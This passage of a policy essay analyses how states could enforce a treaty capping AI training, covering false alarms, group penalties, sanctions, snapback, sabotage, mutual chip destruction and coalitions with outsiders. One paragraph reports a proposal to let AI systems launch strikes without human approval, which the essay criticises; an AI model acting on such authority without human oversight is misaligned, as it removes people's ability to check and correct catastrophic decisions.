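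If the scheme works, no firm ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. All the firms could work this out, but they still have to carry out the price war, because if the cartel excused low prices, its members could cheat without being punished. The punishers are therefore most tempted to forgive when they are almost sure that the accused is innocent.

The running example can show what false alarms cost. Suppose that an alarm leads to a race for one period, after which the cap resumes, and that both states have a discount factor of 0.9. If an alarm follows a real breach with probability D and a period of full compliance with probability f, the cap deters cheating when

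D ≥ f + 0.52 × (1 + 0.9f).

| Chance of a false alarm per period (f) | Chance that a real breach must set off an alarm (D) | Average payoff when both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 2.50 |
| 5% | 59% | 2.44 |
| 10% | 67% | 2.38 |
| 20% | 81% | 2.27 |
| Above 33% | No chance is high enough | – |

False alarms cause needless races and also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. Longer races make up for weak detection but make each false alarm more harmful. With a 5% chance of false alarms, a three-period race would lower the required D from 59% to 26%, but it would also lower the average payoff from 2.44 to 2.34.

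At that rate, even if each race lasted only one period, one would break out about once in 20 periods without any state having cheated, each time with a 40% chance of catastrophe in Gan's numbers. Responding to alarms this way would defeat the treaty's purpose. The parties should therefore respond to an unconfirmed alarm with a penalty they can reverse, such as suspending payments, while inspectors check again. This second check must be quick because it uses up part of the response window.

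Evidence that points to one state allows a penalty with a smaller combined loss than a joint race. If a wrongly accused state pauses for a period while its rival advances, it loses 1.9 and the rival gains 0.7, a combined loss of 1.2, compared with 3.0 in a joint race. The accused state might not accept this comparison, since it bears the whole loss from the inspectors' mistake.

### When the violator is unknown

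Inspectors may also be sure that someone has cheated without knowing who. For example, they might find an unregistered data center in a country outside the treaty and be unable to trace the customer. A treaty with several members could then use a group penalty, which punishes all of them for one member's breach.

Bengt Holmström explained in 1982 why this can work, using a team whose manager can measure its total output but not each worker's effort. If the workers divide what they produce, one who shirks loses only part of the output that their shirking takes from the team. If the manager withholds everyone's pay when output falls short of a target, any worker who shirks loses their full share, so in equilibrium nobody shirks.

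Suppose that three states each deposit an amount F with a neutral holder, and all three lose their deposits if inspectors find a breach but can't tell which state committed it. No state restarts its program in response, so a state that cheats gains 0.7 whether or not inspectors find the breach. If inspectors detect a breach with probability D, each state complies when D × F ≥ 0.7. With a 50% chance of detection, a deposit of 1.4 is enough. If the holder instead fined one state chosen at random after a breach was found, the cheating state would escape the fine two times out of three, so the fine would have to be 4.2.

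The forfeited money must go to a party outside the group. If the holder divided it equally among the three states, each would get its own 1.4 back and there would be no penalty. In Holmström's model, the manager keeps the pay that the team loses, and here a safety research fund could receive the money instead. Anyone the fund supports would then profit from breaches, so they should have no part in the inspections.

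Unlike Holmström's workers, rival states may value each other's losses. A state that cheats under this rule loses 1.4 but makes the other two lose 2.8 between them. If each unit they lose is worth more than half a unit to the cheater, the penalty becomes a reason to cheat. A group penalty may therefore suit a bloc of friendly states better than a treaty that includes both the United States and China.

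### States that answer for their companies

A company could breach the cap without its government's approval. Other states can't easily punish a foreign company, so they would probably punish its government, which is another kind of group penalty. One precedent in international law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space.

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin studied a similar situation in 1996, when they asked why ethnic groups that live side by side so seldom fight. People often can't identify an offender from another group, though the offender's own community can. Fearon and Laitin found two ways the groups can keep the peace. In one, a single person's offense turns the victim's whole group against the offender's group, and fear of this spiral deters offenses. In the other, the victim's group ignores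 the offense because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish the culprit.

Policing within the group and the threat of a spiral of retaliation can both deter offenses, but when an offense does occur, policing confines the damage to the offender, while a spiral can spread from a single misunderstanding. Under a training cap, Washington would punish an American company that trained too large a model, and Beijing would not retaliate as long as Washington did so. A government is better placed than foreign inspectors to police its own companies because it can search offices, question employees and read tax and electricity records.

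But ethnic groups in the theory don't profit from their members' offenses, whereas a government might want the forbidden model. Beijing would need to see that the company had lost the model. A fine wouldn't punish the company if the government quietly repaid it.

The penalty must also leave the state a reason to report breaches it discovers. If a government pays the full penalty even for a breach it reports itself, it will be tempted to hide the evidence. Suppose foreign inspectors have a 32% chance of finding the site. The government then does better to report it only if the penalty after a report is less than 32% of the full one. But if the penalty after a report were zero, the government would have little reason to prevent breaches. The treaty could combine a small charge for every breach with a much larger one for concealment.

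### Punishment in the laboratory

Most of this theory assumes that players punish only when they gain from it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested that assumption with 240 students in Zurich, in an experiment published in 2002. In each round, four students received 20 units each and chose how much to put into a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four, so it benefited the group but cost the giver a net 0.6. In some rounds, the students could then see what the others had given and pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from any of them. They never met the same partners twice, so punishing someone could not benefit them later.

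About 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, most often people who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, 78% of students gave at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it, 76% gave 5 or less. People will evidently pay something to punish a cheat even when they could leave it to others. Voters' anger might likewise help a government keep up an expensive embargo. But the students risked only small sums, and those they punished could not retaliate.

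*On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high cooperation in such games over many rounds, even without punishment. A shared statement of purpose may help a treaty too, though rival states have more reason than students in a laboratory to fear that their partners will use an advantage against them.

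Fehr and Gächter's students knew exactly what the others had given. A 2012 study by Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner removed that certainty for some groups. Groups of three played for 50 rounds, and in each round a player gave either everything or nothing. Some groups saw an accurate record of who had given, while in others the record had a 10% chance of showing a player who had given as one who had not. Some groups could not punish. In the rest, a player could pay 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3 units or by 6, depending on the group.

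With accurate records, players earned more when stronger punishments were available, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. A 10% error rate in the records eliminated this benefit. Players who could use the ordinary punishment then earned less than those who could not punish at all. Players who could use the severe punishment earned about the same as those who could not punish, because the extra cooperation roughly made up for the cost of punishing. A mistake in the game cost a few units of play money, whereas a mistake under a treaty could start a race between two powers.

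## The penalties states could use

The choice of penalty matters almost as much as the quality of the evidence, because a false alarm does less harm if the penalty is mild and easy to reverse. Besides a return to racing, states could use trade restrictions, sanctions that come back automatically, sabotage, military strikes and the destruction of both sides' chips. Four questions help to compare them. Would a state benefit from carrying out the penalty, so that the threat is credible? Does the penalty take effect within the response window? Can states fit it to the size of the breach? Could a state misuse it for some other purpose?

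### Resuming the race

A state that learns of a breach can restart its own program or wait. Gan shows that restarting pays when

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the share of control the state wins back by racing, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else the state values. In the running example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the victim restarts.

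A more dangerous race makes the left side smaller and the right side larger:

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Value of the control won back | Cost of racing | Does the victim restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |

The two sides are equal when the risk of catastrophe from a race is 53%. Above that, the victim would rather let its rival win than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe, so monitoring alone cannot deter a breach. But the cap is also more valuable when the risk is higher. At a risk of 60%, it is worth 2.1 more than a race, compared with 1.5 in the running example.

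These figures use a fixed 20% risk for a lone advance. If advancing alone were as dangerous as racing, a restart would add no danger, and the threat to restart would stay credible up to a risk of 70%. But a state that saw that much danger in advancing alone would not want to cheat, so the hard case is again one where the victim is more worried than the cheat.

A restart can take effect quickly only if the state has kept its chips and researchers ready during the pause. A suspicious rival would find keeping them ready hard to distinguish from preparing to cheat.

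Gan's game allows only a full race or no response, and neither suits a small breach. A milder option would be for the leader to resume training slowly, just fast enough to stay ahead of the follower, as it would under a rising ceiling. This would work less well against a rival with as many chips as the leader.

### Trade and chip restrictions

Trade restrictions are less dangerous than a race, and states can impose them in small steps. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage China to agree to a treaty in the first place. They wrote after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development. They argue that the deal must be mutual because China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. In effect, the United States would refrain from throttling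 in return for China pacing its AI development.

Chips are an obvious thing to restrict, because American companies design most of the best ones. Suppose a chip embargo would lower China's expected share of control in a race from 50% to 40%. The threat of an embargo would then raise China's gain from signing an equal cap from 1.5 to 1.74 and lower the American gain to 1.26, making China keener on a deal and the United States less keen.

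After the treaty begins, the prospect of an embargo likewise makes China easier to deter from cheating and the United States harder to deter. China would want a threat of its own to balance this, and it could threaten to restrict its exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The White House said in October 2025 that China would in effect abolish its controls on these exports. But *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026) reports that Beijing instead quickly added to its means of economic pressure.

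An embargo on chips also works slowly, because a secret program runs on chips it already has. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a pause catches up in 12 months. The model's equations imply that it would need about 15 months if its supply of new chips stopped that day. If the embargo began only when inspectors found the program six months later, the follower would need about 13 months, a delay of about one month.

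States can only threaten restrictions that they have not yet imposed, so the United States had fewer left to threaten after it tightened its chip controls in November 2026. It could still offer to lift the controls in exchange for a treaty and reimpose them after a breach. The administration was divided over how to regulate sales of advanced chips abroad, and officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

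Fear of such responses can stop a government from punishing at all. In 2025 the United States and China escalated their trade and technology restrictions, then negotiated to remove them. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of that year the Trump administration was not using new export controls or sanctions to punish Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the trade truce. A government might likewise be unwilling to risk a truce over an ambiguous report of a hidden data center.

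### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of sanctions, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues, covers 204 episodes since the First World War. They judged 34% at least partly successful. About half of the demands for modest policy changes succeeded, compared with roughly three in ten of the more ambitious demands. A demand that a state give up a secret program to gain control over AI would be one of the ambitious ones.

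Even these figures may be too high. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

But such counts can make sanctions look weaker than they are. Many successful threats never lead to sanctions, so they are easy to miss. The counts also measure whether the target gave in, whereas a treaty only needs to deter cheating in the first place. In the running example, if inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a breach in time, an added penalty of 0.6 is enough to deter it. This holds even if the violator would not give in once sanctions began, as long as it expected to lose that much.

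The penalty must last long enough to do that damage. If the other states would keep up their sanctions only half the time, the sanctions would have to do twice as much damage to the violator, 1.2 instead of 0.6. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found in 2000 that coalitions without the backing of an international organization tend to fall apart after they impose sanctions, as members resume trading with the target. An organization helps governments resist pressure from their own exporters and reassures them that the others are still taking part. A treaty agency could do the same for an embargo, where each member would prefer the others to bear the cost.

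Western controls on trade with communist countries eroded in this way. From 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated them through a committee called CoCom. During the Korean War, the members adopted stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and Japan and other allies soon followed. CoCom lasted until 1994, but companies sometimes evaded its controls. In the 1980s, a subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

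*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares CoCom with current US export controls on China. The first Trump administration restricted exports to particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration then restricted whole classes of advanced technology with military uses while leaving most other trade open. The supply chain for chips is narrow, an advantage CoCom lacked for most goods. An embargo would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and it would be obvious if any of them did not take part.

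The same coalition would be much less useful if the United States broke the treaty. Its members depend on the United States for their defense, and many of the chips they would withhold are American designs. China has reason to doubt that the coalition would ever punish the United States under a treaty enforced mainly through chip supplies.

### Sanctions that return automatically

Governments can also agree on the penalty in advance and let it take effect unless they vote to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked like this. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution to do so.

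Resolution 2231, which the Council passed in July 2015, solved this with a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously failed to comply. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it did not pass one, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member, including one that had made the complaint, could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

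Snapback also makes a breach harder to forgive. Once a complaint had started the 30-day period, Iran would have needed every permanent member of the Security Council to let the sanctions relief continue.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback. Nearly all the other Council members replied that the United States had lost that right by leaving, and the sanctions did not return.

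Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the 15 votes on September 19. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months also got four. The sanctions returned the next day, within the procedure's 30-day limit.

The procedure renewed the sanctions but did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran, Russia and China called the sanctions invalid, so Russia and China, which should have enforced them, refused. Iran also abandoned an arrangement it had made earlier that month to resume inspections. By then the sanctions were no longer the main penalty, since Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June.

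Thirty days would be fast enough for a training cap, even after two years of a pause, when the response window in Gan's model has shrunk to 5.7 months. But the three European governments took six years to start the 30-day countdown. One reason was that they could restore only all the UN sanctions or none, and Iran had threatened to respond by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An automatic penalty for breaching a cap would be easier to use if it came in stages, such as withholding one month's payments after a first finding and confiscating a deposit after a second.

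Snapback would also be easy to misuse in a treaty between two rivals. If either could trigger it alone and veto any reprieve, a false accusation would have the same effect as a true one. Requiring some neutral states to support the complaint would make abuse harder, but it would also give a violator more governments to pressure.

### Sabotage and force

The penalties described so far make a breach less rewarding, but sabotage or a military strike could stop the forbidden program itself. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The three argue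 that the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* explains why supporters welcome the threat of sabotage. If no country can build superintelligence without its rivals crippling the project, development has to proceed on terms that the rivals at least tacitly accept. Development would be slower than in an open race, leaving more time for safety research, and no single country or company would dominate the others. Supporters therefore think governments should prepare for sabotage openly and announce how they would respond to each provocation.

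Some of the running example's numbers support the idea. Suppose that sabotage works half the time and returns both states to the cap, and that the victim races if it fails. The victim's expected payoff is then 1.75, compared with 1.0 from racing at once. It would still choose sabotage if the risk of starting a war in which it lost everything was below 43%. The threat may therefore be quite credible, but a state could also plausibly accept a terrible risk of war because of a mistaken report.

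Successful sabotage also punishes the cheat less than a race does. If both states go back to the cap, the cheat loses only the extra 0.6 it spent on its program and ends up with 1.9. Deterring it therefore requires a 54% chance (0.7/1.3) that its rival finds and stops the program in time, compared with 32% when a race would follow. A treaty that relied on sabotage would need either another penalty, such as a confiscated deposit, or much better inspections.

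Researchers at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have criticized MAIM on several grounds, which Longterm Wiki lists:

- States may not be able to observe how far a rival's project has got. A breakthrough in algorithms, for instance, needs no new building.
- The red lines are unclear. AI improves by degrees, so a state might strike at a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had finished.
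- Sabotage could escalate, and the likeliest opponents have nuclear weapons.
- The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires it to act first, on intelligence that may be wrong.

A cap would partly answer the first two objections. A limit in FLOP gives the parties a definite line, and inspectors help them see who has crossed it. MAIM's supporters also say it could provide a framework for cooperation and verification. The risk of escalation remains, because a government whose data centers are under attack has little reason to care that the treaty permits the attack.

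The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues allows a party to take "protective actions", including military action, to stop a project if there is credible evidence that it aims to build superintelligence. The response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the party must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, travel bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

To prevent misuse, the draft also bars a state from using a protective action to take territory or overthrow a government. The state must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties agree not to treat a justified action as aggression or retaliate for it.

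These conditions would be most useful after a strike, when other governments have to decide whose side to take. Before a strike, the attacking state judges the evidence itself, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, when it took obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. The promise not to retaliate is also weakest between the two main parties, the United States and China. Either might accept a strike on a site in a small country, but neither would be likely to accept one on its own territory.

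### Plan A's mutual destruction of chips

The AI Futures Project wants to make strikes on data centers easier to carry out by arranging them in advance. One principle of its Plan A is that progress should be reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview, if the deal breaks down, the two countries destroy the chips added since it began, for example with kill switches that the rival controls.

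Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would run only while they kept receiving coded messages from China. China would put its data centers in Canada, and its chips would depend on messages from the United States. If either country detected a breach, it would destroy the other's data centers and stop sending the messages.

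Plan A needs such a drastic penalty because it allows the number of chips to grow. Forethought estimates that total computing power would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. States would have days or hours to respond instead of months, which is too little time for sanctions or even a restart.

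Destroying the chips has to be equally fast. If inspectors take several days to find a breach, the cheating state may already have finished its new models or copied them to safety. It could also have prepared to defend its data centers and secretly disabled the kill switches. A third power makes enforcement harder. If China could reach European data centers but the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to stop a European breach.

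Forethought worries most about whether a victim would go through with the destruction. If the victim destroyed its rival's chips, the rival would destroy the victim's chips in return, and expecting this would deter the victim, just as expecting retaliation deters a state from a nuclear attack. Besides data centers, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, and by the late 2030s those factories and robots would make up most of the economy.

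The penalty would also favor the United States over China. Forethought puts the American share of the world's chips in 2040 at 35% and the Chinese share at 20%. Each country would also store a reserve of chips that its rival could not destroy, and the United States would hold 80% of the world's reserves and China 8%. After the destruction, China would have a tenth as many chips as the United States, down from more than half as many.

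Gan's formulas can show how this affects the threat. Suppose a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe with all the chips and 40% with only the reserves, and each country's share of control equals its share of the two countries' chips. Before counting economic losses, destroying the chips instead of racing would gain the United States about 2.1 and China only 0.3. If China put the risk of a race with all the chips below 67%, it would rather race than destroy them, and an American government tempted to cheat would know this.

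Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would strike without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make any detection error an immediate disaster and conflict with the Shenzhen understanding that humans take part in such decisions. Forethought leans towards a different option, which is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave far fewer chips to destroy, but algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the resulting systems might be harder to make safe.

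### Disputes too small for destruction

Most disagreements under a cap would be about something less serious than a secret bid for superintelligence. In July 2026, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's chips but has no procedure for settling smaller disputes.

The post takes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic replies that rivals could do this without a treaty, whereas the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from those that raw power alone would produce.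 Governments may refuse to put their economies at each other's mercy without first knowing how they would settle disputes. The critic also suspects that the lack of a dispute procedure is no accident, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The group would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one that worked, and might develop one later. The author argued that even if governments handled disputes case by case, open research and the threat to destroy chips would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

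The critic also objected that a country could use the threat for other ends. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips, whether or not anyone had cheated. China might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction over something unrelated to AI. By Forethought's figures, America would be more likely to gain, because China would have a much smaller share of the surviving chips. The critic's concern applies in both cases, because either country could refuse to sign if it thought its rival might benefit more.

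The critic also doubts that a trigger could be clear enough. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. But the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. A government that expects such disagreement will think the destruction less likely to follow a real breach and more likely to happen for some other reason.

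Plan A's mechanisms might allow smaller penalties. If chips need regular messages from the rival to keep running, the treaty could let the rival withhold them from a single data center for a few days while a panel considers the dispute. This would cost little, take effect at once and be easy to reverse. A country could still abuse this power to harass its rival, so the treaty would have to limit how often each country could use it and require compensation when the panel found no breach.

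## States that stay outside the cap

A state that never accepts the cap cannot breach it. It may prefer to free-ride, enjoying the greater safety while other states limit their training.

Suppose a small country has no chance of controlling advanced AI and cares only about its survival, which it values at 1. In the running example, it has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the United States and China race and a 90% chance if they pause. It therefore gains 0.3 from the cap whether or not it signs, and signing would bring inspections and restrictions. The two rivals can't free-ride on each other, because in Gan's game a refusal by either of them starts a race.

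A country that can build advanced AI has a stronger reason to stay out, because it can catch up while the leaders pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer could probably catch up within a couple of years.

Even a small chance that an outsider reaches a decisive level of AI during the pause can undo an agreement between the two rivals. Suppose that both rivals would lose everything if this happened, but that the outsider poses no threat to a rival that is racing. A 5% chance lowers the payoff for complying from 2.5 to about 2.37, which raises the chance of detection needed to deter a breach from 32% to 38%. Once the outsider's chance passes about 9%, neither rival will pay for enough inspections and the treaty fails.

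Outsiders can also weaken a cap without building such a system. MIRI notes that members must pay to monitor them, and that a member could move secret research to an outsider's territory. Leading researchers could emigrate there. Companies there that bear no safety costs could undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments to stay out too.

### How large a stable coalition can be

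A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994) used this test in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and found that treaties without an outside enforcer can achieve very little when many countries share the resource.

An FAO paper on environmental treaties works through Barrett's model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. If a country cuts its pollution by q units and all ten together cut theirs by Q, its payoff is

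10Q − 0.125q².

A country that considers only its own benefits cuts 40 units. Treaty members also count each other's benefits, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

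Only three countries join. If one of them left, it would get 4,600, the same as it gets as a member. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it already gets outside. The treaty achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

The members reward joining and punish leaving by cutting more when the coalition grows and less when it shrinks. But they adjust only as far as it serves their interests, and one country's departure changes their best policy only a little.

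In this version of the model, a coalition never has more than three members, whatever the numbers. In other versions, many countries join, but only when cooperation would gain little. The earlier embargo example shows why. Suppose that a state loses 1 by holding back, and that doing so gives each of ten states, itself included, a fixed benefit. A coalition forms only if it is large enough for its members to gain, and it stops growing at that size because the next state would do better outside.

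| Benefit to each state when one holds back | Gain to each if all ten do | Stable number of members | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 20% |

When holding back is worth more, fewer states are needed to make it worthwhile, so more of them can leave it to others.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox. In his version of the model, ten identical countries form five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is one-fifth of the best level.

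Each country's pollution cuts help even if some others make none, so a climate treaty can work with a few countries missing. But the members of a training cap will give it up if a country able to build superintelligence stays out. That country can't free-ride for long, so it has a reason to join that no climate treaty offers. The paradox therefore applies mainly to states the cap can do without. Their refusal does less harm, but somebody still has to pay for inspections, chip tracking and intelligence.

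### Paying outsiders to join

Members of a small coalition can share some of their gains with outsiders that agree to join. In the FAO example, a fourth country needs 600 to be as well off inside as outside. If the three members pay it 200 each, they end up with 5,400 instead of 4,600, and the fourth country is no worse off.

But now each of the three original members would rather leave, because it would get 6,200 outside, provided the other three kept cooperating, and only 5,400 inside. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) identified this limit in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*. Payments that members finance themselves can enlarge a coalition, but only with some form of commitment, such as a promise by the original members not to leave.

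If enough countries are committed to staying in the treaty, they can pay all the others to join. Suppose that five of the ten countries are committed. The only country outside would get 32,600, compared with 20,000 inside, so the five must pay each newcomer 12,600. This leaves each of the five with 7,400, slightly more than the 7,000 they would get as a coalition of five. Three committed countries could not afford to pay the other seven. They would do best to pay two countries to join, which would leave each of the three with about 5,930.

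MIRI's draft agreement would make leaving difficult. A state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence, and the other members may still act against it if it then races to build one. These terms might keep a middle-sized country in the agreement. The United States or China could refuse to hand over its chips, so their commitment would still depend on deposits and the fear of a race.

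The payers may also free-ride on each other. The FAO paper considers rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve wildlife, when each rich country would prefer that the others pay. In one set of simulations, as many as 71 rich countries could sustain full cooperation in a case where they gained almost nothing from it, but only three could in a case where they gained a great deal. The Multilateral Fund has avoided this problem for three decades, but its costs have been modest. A fund to pay every country that might someday train a large model could cost much more.

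### Shutting outsiders out

A coalition can instead make it expensive to stay outside. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade. Its members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990, and imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, starting in 1993. They also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs, but it had fewer places to sell them. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. The trade restrictions worked alongside the Fund's payments, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

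A trade ban becomes more powerful as the coalition grows. Suppose that restraint still costs a state 1 and benefits each of ten states by 0.3, and that any two states on opposite sides of the ban lose 0.2 each in trade. A state then gains by joining only if at least seven of the other nine have joined. If fewer have, the net trade it saves by joining is worth less than 0.7, which is the cost of restraint minus the state's own benefit from it. So either all ten states or none of them might join.

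The Montreal Protocol was set to take effect only after it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. The first members therefore knew they would not be giving up most of their trade. A treaty capping AI training could set a similar condition, taking effect only once its members included all the main chip producers and held most of the world's chips.

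Starting large may not be enough if states doubt that others will follow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared benefit at best creates a game of this kind, in which the players can't be relied on to reach the better outcome. In their laboratory experiment, the link sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how the potential gains from trade compared with those from the shared benefit. When the link fails, it can also damage trade.

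Nordhaus proposed a climate club on similar lines. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. This is simpler than taxing each product by the carbon emitted in making it. Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it changes the payoffs of the original game. A return to racing is an internal penalty because racing is already a move in the game. External penalties are useful for a cap because members can impose them without making AI more dangerous.

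In Nordhaus's simulations, the only coalitions that were stable without penalties made minimal emissions cuts. The Niskanen Center cites figures showing that a 3% tariff gave countries a strong incentive to join a club with a $25 carbon price. Fairly low tariffs still attracted high participation at prices up to $50. Tariffs also raise prices for the members' own consumers, as the Niskanen Center points out, so members have to hope that they will rarely use them.

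Bourany (2024) finds that a climate club has to accept a lower carbon tax to include more countries. A cap on AI training leaves less room for this compromise, because a cap set above the dangerous level would attract members without protecting them.

### MIRI's terms for outsiders

Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club. Its members share something valuable, each gains even after meeting its dues, they can exclude or penalize outsiders with little loss to themselves, and nobody wants to leave. Protection from superintelligence fails the third condition, since a coalition that prevents a catastrophe protects outsiders too. Access to chips meets that condition better. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", so a coalition can find it, withhold it and count it.

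MIRI's proposal uses access to chips as both reward and penalty. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer members would get technical help and a discount on the costs. The founding states would pay for most of the monitoring early on, when it is most expensive. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, or sell AI services in member countries. States that had many chips and still refused to join could face broader trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans.

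*Article VI* of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the right to make and hold chips without provoking a response from other states as an incentive to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries through the cloud unless the members banned this too. A ban would give outsiders more reason to build their own supply, but without one, a country that can rent all the computing power it wants for permitted work loses little by staying out.

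To stop expertise from leaving, members would, under MIRI's proposal, bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so outsiders would have to offer more to hire them. A ban on teaching and publishing would be hard to reconcile with academic freedom in many democracies, and some governments might refuse to join because of it.

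These terms are more likely to persuade a free-rider than a state that seeks control over AI. A country with no AI program would give up fairly little by joining and would lose chips and trade by staying out, so even mild pressure could be enough. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept severe sanctions. MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat such states. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the cap would have failed if a state outside it built superintelligence the same way.

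MIRI would therefore let members disable or destroy an outsider's project as a last resort. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so an outsider, unlike a member, could legally regard an attack on its data centers as aggression.

### What Plan A offers other states

Plan A relies more on rewards. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would eventually bring other countries into the deal as observers with some influence but no real vote. These countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. They would also confine rapid AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties could monitor. Scott Alexander calls the offer a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI.

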